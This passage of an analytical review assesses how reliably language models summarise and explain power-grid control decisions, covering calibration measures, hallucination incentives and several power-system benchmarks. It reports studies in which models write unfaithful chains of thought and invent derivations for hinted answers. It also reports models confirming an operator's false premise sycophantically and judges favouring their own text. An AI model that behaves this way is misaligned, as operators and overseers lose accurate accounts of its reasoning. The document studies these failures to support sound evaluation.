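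OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Having to produce text does not prevent this, since "I don't know" is also text. The evidence is also against Ackermann and Emanuilov's stronger objection, that a model cannot tell when to say it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, which would be hard to explain if they had no usable signal of their own uncertainty. In the SimpleQA experiment, models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

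The dispute matters less than it seems to for a number in a grid summary, because the 87% can be checked against the log whichever side is right. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system that never hallucinates, which combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose something close to this. Neither proposal helps much with the false reason, because the log does not contain the controller's reasons.

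Models may also ignore the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty, varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked for a confidence level along with each decision to answer or abstain. The models almost never abstained, even at extreme penalties. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, it should have answered only when it was at least 91% confident, but its decisions matched that rule just 19% of the time. Its stated confidence was still useful, because when the researchers had ordinary software apply the rule to it, the model's average score (scaled by the penalty) rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

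The models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded better to stated penalties, probably because they were larger and the questions were easier. All four models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

These results suggest that writing "answer only if you are sure" in an assistant's instructions is a weak safeguard, but they do not refute the incentive account, which is mainly about what developers reward while they build a model. Training with the penalty may work better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports competitive calibration from such a method, but warns that the threshold describes ideal behaviour and does not guarantee how a particular model will behave.

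Another objection is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports the view of Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that people would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance 30% of the time, and that estimating uncertainty could need much more computing. The safeguard of answering twice and comparing the answers does need more computing, since it takes three calls to the model instead of one. Operators might be more tolerant than the public, because they can check the measurement themselves. But if an assistant declined to answer a third of their questions on a bad night, they would probably stop asking.

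### What a stated confidence is worth

An assistant could attach a confidence level to each statement and leave the decision to the operator. This helps only if the confidence levels are calibrated. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

If an assistant gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error, the most common measure, averages such gaps over all levels of confidence, giving more weight to levels with more answers. The Brier score squares the difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the squares. In this example, the score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10, or 0.25. Lower is better, and an assistant that said 50% every time would also score 0.25.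 A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

An assistant can have a low calibration error and still be useless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a model with a calibration error of 0.005 and an accuracy of 0%. Its calibration error was low because it put its confidence at about half a percent, close to its actual accuracy.

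Accuracy is an equally poor guide to calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a baseline that answered at random with suitably low confidence. Two models beat the human tester, so poor calibration is not inevitable. However, newer models were not always better, and the test used multiple-choice questions rather than control-room summaries.

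On harder material, a model's confidence ranking can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then asked it to settle 87 of them. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were some help in choosing which answers to doubt first.

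Small models do much worse when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This matters for grids because Grid-Orch's local model and the model in eGridGPT's first test were both in this size range.

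*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's stated confidence is more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. This explanation is probably too simple, since some models' stated confidence is informative. But *Distilling Self-Consistency* cites evidence that the internal signals for being right and for sounding sure are separate, so one can change while the other stays the same. Tests on grid questions are needed to measure how well either signal works there and how often models abstain.

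### Written reasoning and real reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so an operator might reasonably treat it as one.

Researchers test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that marks one option as correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, its explanation should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason do so less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that they often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. The survey also describes "silent error corrections", in which a model fixes a mistake internally but leaves it in the written steps.

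*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes another kind of experiment, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found cases in which the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer it had been given. This was visible in the trace but not in the model's written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

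Another method is to tamper with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers insert a mistake into the written steps or replace them with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the steps probably didn't produce it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. *One Faithful Pass* reports a similar pattern, with models depending more on their written steps when a problem takes a lot of computation. So if an assistant adds up the spare capacity of six lines in its text, the text is fairly likely to show how it got the total. These findings offer less reassurance about a question like "Why did the controller switch?", because the assistant can give a plausible reply, such as "Line A was overloaded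 and the switching relieved it", without working anything out.

The operator's wording can make this worse by hinting at an answer, as in "It switched because of the overload on line A, right?" *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that the people who rate models' answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. If the overload was not the reason, the assistant may well confirm it anyway and describe the physics correctly, leaving the operator more confident in a false explanation.

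When a separate controller made the decision, even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not show that the assistant's explanation is correct, because it could accurately record how the assistant inferred the wrong reason. In a system such as Grid-Agent, where the language model picks the action itself, the chain of thought might at least be evidence about the decision.

### The errors that nobody catches

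An error in a summary does most of its harm if the reader misses it. Let n be the number of answers, e the share that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that the reader catches. The number of undetected errors is then

n × e × (1 − d).

A more accurate assistant can lead to more undetected errors if the operator trusts it more and catches fewer of its mistakes. If 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong and the operator catches 80% of the errors, 1.0 error per 100 answers goes undetected (100 × 0.05 × 0.2). If a better assistant gets only 2% wrong but the operator, having come to trust it, catches 40% of the errors, 1.2 go undetected (100 × 0.02 × 0.6). The operator's detection rate could fall from 80% to 50% before the improvement disappeared (100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.0).

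These rates are invented. Only experiments with people can show whether operators check less as an assistant gets better, and by how much. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a false claim that the grid is secure could do far more harm than a loading figure that is off by a few percentage points.

The detection rate can fall even if the operator checks as carefully as ever, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose 100 answers contain three wrong numbers, which the operator catches 95% of the time by glancing at a screen, and two false reasons, which she catches 10% of the time. On average, she misses 0.15 wrong numbers and 1.8 false reasons. If the utility then installs software that removes every wrong number, the assistant's error rate drops from 5% to 2%, but the average number of errors she misses drops only from 1.95 to 1.8.

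## Benchmark tests of language models on power-system questions

To estimate how many errors an operator will miss, we need to know how many the assistant makes. Researchers measure this by giving language models a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and counting the correct answers. The first power-system benchmarks resembled school exams, but those of 2026 also include tasks that require the model to search records or run simulations.

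### From multiple choice to open questions

*ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the earliest benchmarks of language models on power-system questions, dating from 2024. Its 1,371 true/false, multiple-choice and short-answer questions cover general knowledge, dispatch, the monitoring of operations, and black start (restarting a grid after a total blackout). The scoring covers six qualities, including factuality, logic and stability. Some questions mention invented engineering concepts to test whether a model recognises them as fictional.

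*GAIA* (2024) describes how developers tested their language model for dispatch work on ElecBench. The largest version of the model beat GPT-3.5 on most measures and scored slightly below GPT-4. This ranking is weak evidence because GPT-4 helped to write the questions and graded the answers, including its own. The models are also several generations old, so ElecBench is now mainly of historical interest.

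The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) had 94 experts write more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, then tested each language model on them three times. On multiple-choice questions, the leading models scored between 83% and 86%. When they had to write their own answers, their accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points.

EPRI's slide deck *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives scores for four models that could search the web. All four scored 88% on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% and Grok 4 52%. These scores give harder questions more weight. A utility that looked only at the multiple-choice results would have seen no difference between the models.

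Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. Suppose each question has four options, and GPT-5 knows 67% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would then score about 75% (67 + 33/4). If it could always rule out two of the wrong options, it would score about 84%, still below 88%. The model may also recognise some correct answers that it could not have produced, and the grading of free text may be stricter. According to EPRI Journal (2026), the open questions were a rewritten subset of the multiple-choice ones, so the choice of subset could also explain some of the gap. The open-question scores are more relevant to grid operation, because an operator who asks why a voltage is falling doesn't get four options to choose from.

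EPRI reports that the top models scored between 46% and 71% on expert-level questions. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports 63% for GPT-5 and between 46% and 59% for the other models on the hardest open questions, so its top score is lower than EPRI's. In both accounts, even the best model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Web search added only 2% to 4% to the scores, and EPRI warns that it can bring in irrelevant or misleading material.

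The models in those results date from 2025. According to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, EPRI adds results as it evaluates new models, and utilities will test assistants in their own work through pilots. In August, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, a project to develop a common risk framework and an open-source tool for assessing whether an AI system is ready for use at a utility. The announcement contains no new model scores.

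EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and do little harm, and lists summarisation as an example. This is sensible for summaries of technical reports, but a summary of a contingency analysis is different because an operator may act on it within minutes and have no easy way to see that a case is missing.

### Ten models without tools

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, tested more directly for the kinds of failure that could mislead an operator. They wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories:

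- *Calculations*, such as finding the best place for a small generator.
- *Topology*, meaning which parts of a network connect to which.
- *Limit violations*, such as finding every bus whose voltage is out of range.
- *False premises*, where the question may contain an untrue assumption.
- *Missing information*, where the question may not contain enough to answer it.

Two of the researchers independently prepared reference answers, using solvers for the calculations and limit violations, and then compared them. Ten models answered the questions without search, code or a solver. The prompts didn't encourage the models to challenge a question or admit that they could not answer it. Two researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 97.85% and settled the other 43 by discussion.

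Overall, the models got 39.35% right. The table shows five of the ten, with the average for all of them.

| Model | Calculations | Topology | Limit violations | False premises | Missing information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 70% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% | 82.5% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55% | 32.5% | 25% | 80% | 82.5% | 55% |
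| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 20% | 17.5% | 60% | 65% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 20% | 10% | 27.5% | 40% | 21.5% |
| Average of all ten | 31% | 30% | 21.75% | 55.25% | 58.75% | 39.35% |

The overall average of 39.35% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Six of the ten models have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Four of the ten scored below 25%, and without those four the average would be 51.5%. The small models are relevant because utilities that keep their data in-house may run models of this size, but the overall average is not a fair estimate for a leading model. The test included no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4.

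Each category has only 40 questions, so one answer changes a model's category score by 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% on limit violations (25 of 40), with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 76%. Each model answered each question only once, so the scores don't measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

Limit violations were the hardest category for most of the models. To find the voltage violations in a six-bus network, a model without tools has to solve the power flow in text and then compare each voltage with its limit. The answer counts as wrong if it misses a violation, reports one that doesn't exist or names the wrong component. Chowdhury and colleagues did not separate errors in the calculation from errors in the comparison. An assistant like Grid-Orch gets the voltages from a simulator, so it only has to compare them with the limits and should make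 fewer errors. GPT-5.4's score is a good reason not to ask a chatbot without a solver whether a grid is within its limits, but it is weak evidence of how often Grid-Orch would misreport a violation.

Although PS-HalluBench is named after hallucination, its score is the share of correct answers. A voltage miscalculated by 3% counts the same as an invented power line. (The graders allowed an error of 2% for most numerical answers.) The researchers also did not score how confident the wrong answers sounded, so the benchmark measures errors in general rather than confident errors.

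### Questions that have no answer

The benchmark's category on missing information comes closest to testing for confident errors. Of its 40 questions, 21 lack essential information and 19 can be answered. The models got 77.9% of the answerable questions right, but identified the others as unanswerable only 41.4% of the time.

One sample question, in abbreviated form, describes a line without losses between two buses, with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 per unit. It asks which way active power flows, meaning the power that does useful work. Someone who thinks of batteries might answer that it flows from the higher voltage to the lower. On an alternating-current line, however, the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is

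P = V₁ × V₂ × sin(δ₁ − δ₂) / X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the sizes of the voltages and X is the reactance of the line, which is its opposition to alternating current. The angles δ₁ and δ₂ give the position of each voltage in its cycle. The direction depends entirely on which angle is larger, and the question gives neither.

Suppose X is 0.1 per unit. If bus 1 is 5 degrees ahead, P is 1.00 × 1.01 × 0.087/0.1, or about 0.88 per unit, flowing from bus 1 to bus 2. If bus 1 is 5 degrees behind, the same amount flows the other way. Both cases fit the question, so the right response is to say that the angles are missing. The difference in voltage magnitude mainly affects reactive power, so a model that has learned that power flows from higher to lower voltage can give a fluent but wrong explanation.

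Answerable questions test whether a model can do the engineering correctly, while unanswerable ones test whether it can detect that the engineering cannot be done. The unanswerable questions are worded as if they had an answer, and both this wording and the usual training incentives encourage a model to guess. The models gave unsupported answers in 123 of 210 attempts at these questions.

The category's average of 58.75% is only 6.25 percentage points above what a program would score by replying "there is not enough information" to everything, because 21 of the 40 questions have no answer. The best models did much better. Chowdhury and colleagues don't break down the results for answerable and unanswerable questions by model, but GPT-5.4 missed only five of the 40, so it must have recognised at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable ones. The models in this test had no instruction to report missing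 data, but an assistant could be given one.

In one false-premise question, a line has failed in a ten-bus network, and an unreliable report suggests that this has cut off bus 7. The question asks how much temporary generation bus 7 needs, but a careful engineer would first check whether another line still connects it. Operators ask questions like this when they are working from an incomplete or mistaken report, and an assistant that accepts the premise could recommend starting an unnecessary generator. The models correctly answered 54.7% of the questions with false premises and 57.5% of those with true ones, but only eight questions had true premises, too few to show that the models handle both types equally well.

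### Adding network data and a solver

Chowdhury and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 some of the help a grid assistant would normally have. They first repeated the 40 topology questions with verified data on how the standard test networks connect. The score rose from 28 right answers (70%) to 39 (97.5%). The model corrected 11 of its wrong answers and still answered correctly every question it had got right before.

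Most of the improvement came from the 30 questions that had required GPT-5.4 to remember a standard network, where its correct answers rose from 19 to 29. The other ten questions already listed the connections, and it answered nine of them correctly before and ten after. GPT-5.4 could evidently read a list of connections fairly well, and its main weakness was recalling one. A real utility's network would be harder to recall because most of its data are confidential, so an assistant that lacks the current network model should not answer such questions.

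In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 had to place one to three small generators in a simulated distribution network. The best placement was the one with the lowest value of

J = power losses + 3 × Σ(|V| − 1)²,

where the sum adds up the squared distance of every bus voltage from its nominal value of 1. There were 40 cases, with up to 2,278 possible placements. The model could propose ten placements for the solver to test. It proposed them all at once, in two rounds of five, or in five rounds of two, and saw the solver's results between rounds. The software then chose the best of the placements that the solver had tested. For comparison, the researchers gave the same ten tests to three simple programs that contain no language model.

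| Method | Found the best placement | Average gap from the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choice and solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.025 s |
| Rule of thumb and solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.024 s |
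| Greedy search and solver | 35% | 3.3% | 0.024 s |

All three versions with a solver ran the same number of solver tests, so the rise from 42.5% to 70% came from seeing results before making the next proposal. This is good evidence that the model could use the feedback. It compared less well with simple programs. GPT-5.4 on its own did slightly worse than ten random choices checked by a solver. The rule of thumb, which ranks placements by nearby demand and distance along the network, matched two rounds of GPT-5.4 in a tiny fraction of the time, although the rule's failures were much worse. Greedy search, which builds on the best result so far, found the best placement less often than five rounds of GPT-5.4 but came nearly as close on average.

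None of these methods was necessary, since the researchers had found the best placements by testing every combination. Testing all 2,278 combinations at the speed of the simple programs would take about five or six seconds, perhaps longer on the largest networks. A designer who wants the right placement should use an ordinary search program and leave the language model to describe the result.

### True findings that miss the worst cases

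*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to decide which simulations to run. The team, which includes the builders of the Greek digital twin, wanted to catch what they call "false-safe" conclusions, in which an assistant treats a dangerous case as safe without a calculation to support the claim.

The first test uses a 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers. There are 1,035 ways to lose two of them at once. A model can simulate at most 80 of these double outages, then must submit up to 20 as the most severe. A hidden program simulates all 1,035, finds the worst 20, and checks which of those the model both simulated and reported. It ignores any case the model reported without simulating.

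The researchers ran each model on eight versions of the network with different demand and generation. GPT-5.5 found an average of six of the 20 worst cases (30%), but its results varied widely between versions. Three models that ran locally did much worse. Qwen3.5 found 8.1%, less than a percentage point from random choice, while Command-R found 1.9% and Mistral-Nemo 1.3%. Command-R had simulated 13.1% of the worst cases, but it submitted a report in only one of the eight runs.

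A simple rule did better than all of the models. It ranks pairs of lines by how heavily loaded they are before anything fails, then simulates the first 80. This found 51.9% of the worst 20 pairs. The models could use the same ranking as a tool, so GPT-5.5 would have scored higher by simulating the pairs in that order.

Every outage that GPT-5.5 reported was backed by a simulation, so a check that traced each one to a solver result would have passed the whole report. But on average the report left out 14 of the 20 worst outages, so an engineer who took it for a list of the worst outages would typically have missed most of them. GPT-5.5 did better at finding the single worst case. The most severe outage it reported averaged 96% of the true maximum severity.

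The limit of 80 simulations is artificial for a network this small, but large grids have far too many double outages to simulate them all in a control room. The simulations cover only overloads and islands (disconnected parts of the grid), not voltages. Mylonas and colleagues present the results as a pilot, not a final ranking of models. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, extends the approach to how a grid behaves just after a disturbance.

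### Wrong answers from the right records

An assistant that summarises control decisions usually already has the results, and it has to read them correctly, pick out what matters and put it into words. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how well models read results, because it recorded both what each model retrieved and whether its answer was right.

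The benchmark uses two years of generated data for 761 imaginary pieces of power equipment, with 13.35 million hourly records and 24,939 documents. Its 300 questions fall into three groups. In the first, the model must take an inspection report and work out from later measurements how the equipment changed. In the second, it must apply the right rule for the conditions described in a fault report. In the third, it must compare several pieces of equipment. Models can search files, read measurements and run Python, with limits of 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question. An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right.

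GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average across the three question groups, at 74.2%, followed by GLM-5.3 at 63.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0% on inspection questions and 88.9% on fault questions, but only 48.7% on comparison questions, where most of the nine models scored close to zero.

Some of the low scores come from trouble with the tools rather than with the data. On the fault questions, 81% of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls failed. It identified about 91% of the sources it needed but read only 41% of the evidence. All the models used the same interface, and Qwen3.8-Max might do better with a different one.

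The inspection questions are a better test of reading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-Evolving each retrieved about 96% of the evidence they needed, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 50.0% of the questions correctly and Doubao-Seed-Evolving 86.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to later steps, such as finding the hour when something first happened, and to composing the final answer. Summarising an alarm log takes the same kind of work, so an operator who asks when a line first exceeded its limit could get the wrong hour even though the assistant retrieved the correct log.

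On comparisons in PowerBench, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.0% of the individual parts right but only 48.7% of the complete answers. An operator who checked one part at random would often find it correct and might then trust an answer that is wrong elsewhere. The data are synthetic, though, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as the accuracy a utility would see in use.

A prototype from Texas A&M University comes even closer to the summarising task. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues ran a power-flow script on a 40-bus model of Hawaii's grid and gave the printed results to a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They tested the language model before and after further training on material from power-system textbooks. Both versions correctly reported 27.60 MW at bus 33 and found no voltage violations.

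These are examples, not an error rate. The paper uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the further-trained model's answers to textbook questions with reference answers. This is a poor test of a grid summary, because a summary with one wrong number is still very similar to the correct one. Slavchev and colleagues say that leaving the calculations to the script effectively prevents invented numbers, but the model can still copy a number from the wrong row.

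They preferred the further-trained version's summaries partly because of their professional engineering tone, and noted that the original version tended to list the results mechanically. The mechanical list may be safer for an operator because it is easier to compare with the printed results and adds fewer connecting phrases, such as the further-trained version's "at the cost of increased system losses". That phrase presents the losses as a trade-off for some other benefit, and an operator would need another simulation to check whether that is true.

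PowerBench and PowerAgentBench-SS each measure some of the errors that summaries of grid control decisions can contain. But neither they nor PS-HalluBench includes a trained controller whose choice the model must explain, so even a perfect score on all three would not show that an assistant gives the real reason for a switching action.

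## Experiments on explaining a control agent's choices

A few research teams have had a language model explain a choice that another program made, which those benchmarks don't test. They usually run a separate tool to measure what influenced the program, then have the language model turn the tool's output into sentences. The explanation can be wrong because the tool identified the wrong influences or because the language model misdescribed the right ones. All of these experiments used simulations or stored data, and only XRL-LLM covers a separately trained controller on a power network.

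### Dividing a decision between two inputs

The most common tool is Shapley-value attribution. It comes from game theory, where it divides a prize among players who won it together. Here, the players are the controller's inputs and the prize is the change in its output.

Suppose a controller must decide whether to switch on a capacitor, a device that raises nearby voltages. It has two inputs, the voltages at bus A and bus B, and both are low. If both voltages were typical, the probability of it switching on the capacitor would be 10%. With the actual readings, it is 80%. Shapley attribution divides the extra 70 percentage points between the two voltages.

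To do this, we replace the typical readings with the actual ones, one at a time. With only A's actual reading, the probability is 30%, and with only B's it is 20%. How much each reading adds depends on the order, so we average over both orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 50 points (30% to 80%) |
| B first | 60 points (20% to 80%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
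| Average | 40 points | 30 points |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 70. For a controller with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over every such S. The term f(S) is the controller's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have typical ones. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2, so A gets (20 + 60)/2 = 40, as in the table.

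A Shapley value shows how much a reading influenced the controller, not what is happening on the grid. If the meter at bus A is broken and the true voltage there is normal, A still correctly gets its 40 points, because the false reading influenced the controller. But the sentence "The controller acted because voltage had dropped at bus A" would be false. The 40 points also don't show that the capacitor will help. Checking that requires a power flow calculation.

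Replacing some actual readings with typical ones can also describe a grid that could not exist, because neighbouring buses usually have similar voltages. The controller's response to such a mixture may reveal little about how it behaves on real grids.

### How XRL-LLM writes an explanation

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) applied this method to a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated distribution network with 33 buses. The controller's 37 inputs are the bus voltages and the settings of two capacitor banks and two tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage ratio. It has nine possible actions, including doing nothing. In 50 test runs, it reduced the number of buses with voltage violations by 90.5% and cleared every violation in 58% of the runs.

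The 37 inputs can form about 137 billion different sets, so the team used KernelSHAP, which estimates the Shapley values from a sample, here only 80 sets per decision. They then gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the three inputs with the largest values, along with the voltage at every bus, the chosen action, and background on voltage limits, devices and the network's layout. They instructed the model to describe the situation, link the action to the three inputs through a chain of physical causes, predict the effect on voltages, and identify buses to monitor.

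GPT-4o-mini has to supply the chain of causes itself, and predict the effect of the action without a power flow for the grid afterwards.

In one of the paper's examples, the explanation attributes a low voltage at Bus 17 to heavy loading on "the downstream lateral branch" and recommends the capacitor at Bus 24. Elsewhere, the paper describes Bus 24 as downstream of Bus 17. In the standard 33-bus network, with buses numbered from 0 as in the paper, Bus 17 is at the far end of the main line, so nothing is downstream of it. Bus 24 is on a separate branch that leaves the main line near the substation, and a capacitor there would raise the voltage at Bus 17 only slightly. Unless the team changed the layout, the explanation is wrong about the grid, and an operator who didn't know the network would have no reason to doubt it.

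### What the faithfulness score measures

Jadhav and colleagues tested whether the inputs KernelSHAP picked had driven the controller's choice. They took the bus with the largest Shapley value and changed the demand there in the simulation so that its voltage moved towards its nominal value. They then solved the power flow again and counted the attribution as faithful if the controller chose a different action. They repeated this for each of the top three inputs and averaged the results.

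Across all loadings, the top three inputs averaged 0.66. The average was only 0.52 under light loading, meaning that correcting a supposedly important input left the action unchanged almost half the time. The average rose with demand, reaching 0.81 under critical loading, when demand is about a third above normal. The top-ranked input alone scored 0.89 under heavy loading and 0.86 under critical loading.

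This trend is weak evidence for the claim, in the abstract of the version in the journal *Energies*, that attributions are most reliable when the stakes are high. There were only 30 scenarios across four loadings. The critical-loading scores match seven scenarios (6/7 is 0.86, and 17 out of 21 checks is 0.81), and the light-loading score matches 11 out of 21 checks. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 92% for critical loading and 32% to 72% for light loading. Allowing for correlation between the three checks in each scenario would widen them. In a later comparison, the same method scored 0.74 under critical loading.

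The correction to nominal voltage is also larger under critical loading, because a bus at 0.91 per unit is further from nominal than one at 0.98. A larger correction is more likely to alter the controller's action, whether or not KernelSHAP picked the right bus. The paper doesn't report how often the action changes after a correction at a randomly chosen bus, which would help to separate the effect of the correction's size from that of KernelSHAP's choice.

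Even a successful check doesn't show that the controller was responding to Bus 17 in particular. Reducing demand there also raises the voltage at Buses 15 and 16, so the check would succeed if the controller had been responding to either of them. Jadhav and colleagues accepted this to keep the simulated grid physically possible, which is reasonable, but the result is better evidence that low voltage in that area mattered than that the reading at Bus 17 did.

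More importantly for an operator, the check does not cover the text GPT-4o-mini writes. Suppose the model writes, "Bus 17 is low because of heavy demand on its branch, and the capacitor at Bus 24 will bring it back within limits." The check can succeed for Bus 17 even if both the stated cause and the predicted effect are false. The 0.81 is a score for the attributions, not the share of explanations that are true.

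### One model as writer and judge

The team scored the explanations with G-Eval, in which a language model rates each one from 1 to 5 against written criteria. GPT-4o-mini both wrote XRL-LLM's explanations and rated them. It also rated a ranked list of the Shapley values, and sentences that a simple program built from the same values using a fixed template.

| Text | Accuracy | Actionability | Completeness | Conciseness | Overall |
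|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of values | 2.82 | 1.64 | 2.24 | 3.15 | 2.46 |
| Template | 3.32 | 2.35 | 2.83 | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| XRL-LLM | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.17 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

The list and the template scored lower for accuracy than a paragraph in which a language model made up the connections, even though they copy their numbers straight from the data and so have little opportunity to be wrong. Accuracy was judged by whether the text correctly describes the grid, the action and the physical relationships between them, so a text that leaves out those relationships can lose points without containing an error. The accuracy score of 4.12 is therefore a poor guide to how often XRL-LLM's explanations are false.

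The biggest gain was in actionability, which is scored on whether the text tells an operator what to do next. The template gives no advice, so it was bound to score badly on this measure. The judge wasn't told which method had produced each text, but a list, a template and a fluent paragraph are easy to tell apart. Language models may also give higher scores to their own writing, and the experiment had no second judge to test for that.

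The differences from the template were statistically significant on every measure except conciseness. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini generally rates XRL-LLM's text higher, but not that its ratings are right. Jadhav and colleagues cite research supporting language models as judges of text quality, and a correlation of 0.514 between G-Eval's ratings and people's ratings of summaries. That is moderate agreement, since 1 would mean identical rankings, and it comes from ordinary summarisation tasks rather than from engineers reading about voltage control. No operators read XRL-LLM's explanations as part of the test, so the score of 4.13 doesn't measure whether an operator would understand the decision.

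The team also replaced KernelSHAP with two other attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to the controller's behaviour near the current readings, and gradient saliency measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly.

| Attribution method | Faithfulness, all loadings | Faithfulness, critical loading | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.08 |
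| LIME | 0.53 | 0.67 | 3.96 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.72 |

KernelSHAP did best, which is some evidence that it finds real influences. The inputs that gradient saliency picked failed the faithfulness check more than half the time, but the language model's text based on them still scored 3.72. The template sentences based on KernelSHAP's better attributions scored 3.09. The judge evidently gave good writing more weight than good attributions. It had no access to the controller, so it couldn't check whether a plausible reason was true.

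The other experiments changed one part of the system at a time:

- *Number of inputs.* Three attributions gave the best score (4.15), compared with 3.51 for one and 3.57 for ten. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that with ten, the model may invent connections between inputs that barely mattered.
- *Background.* On 15 critical-loading scenarios, the score was 4.23 with all the background and 2.80 without any.
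- *Language model.* GPT-4 scored 4.12 and Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 3.33. (The paper calls GPT-4 the default in this experiment and GPT-4o-mini the default elsewhere.)
- *Randomness.* The score fell from 4.07 to 3.52 when the team raised the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Scores for repeated explanations of the same decision also varied more.

The last experiment measured the consistency of the scores but not of the reasons given. Two explanations of the same action could identify different buses as the cause and both score 4.

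Jadhav and colleagues call XRL-LLM a proof of concept and say they used an automated judge because a full user study was not feasible for a short paper. They write in the introduction to their March 2026 preprint that the conclusion discusses limitations, but it doesn't.

### Giving the language model a reliability score

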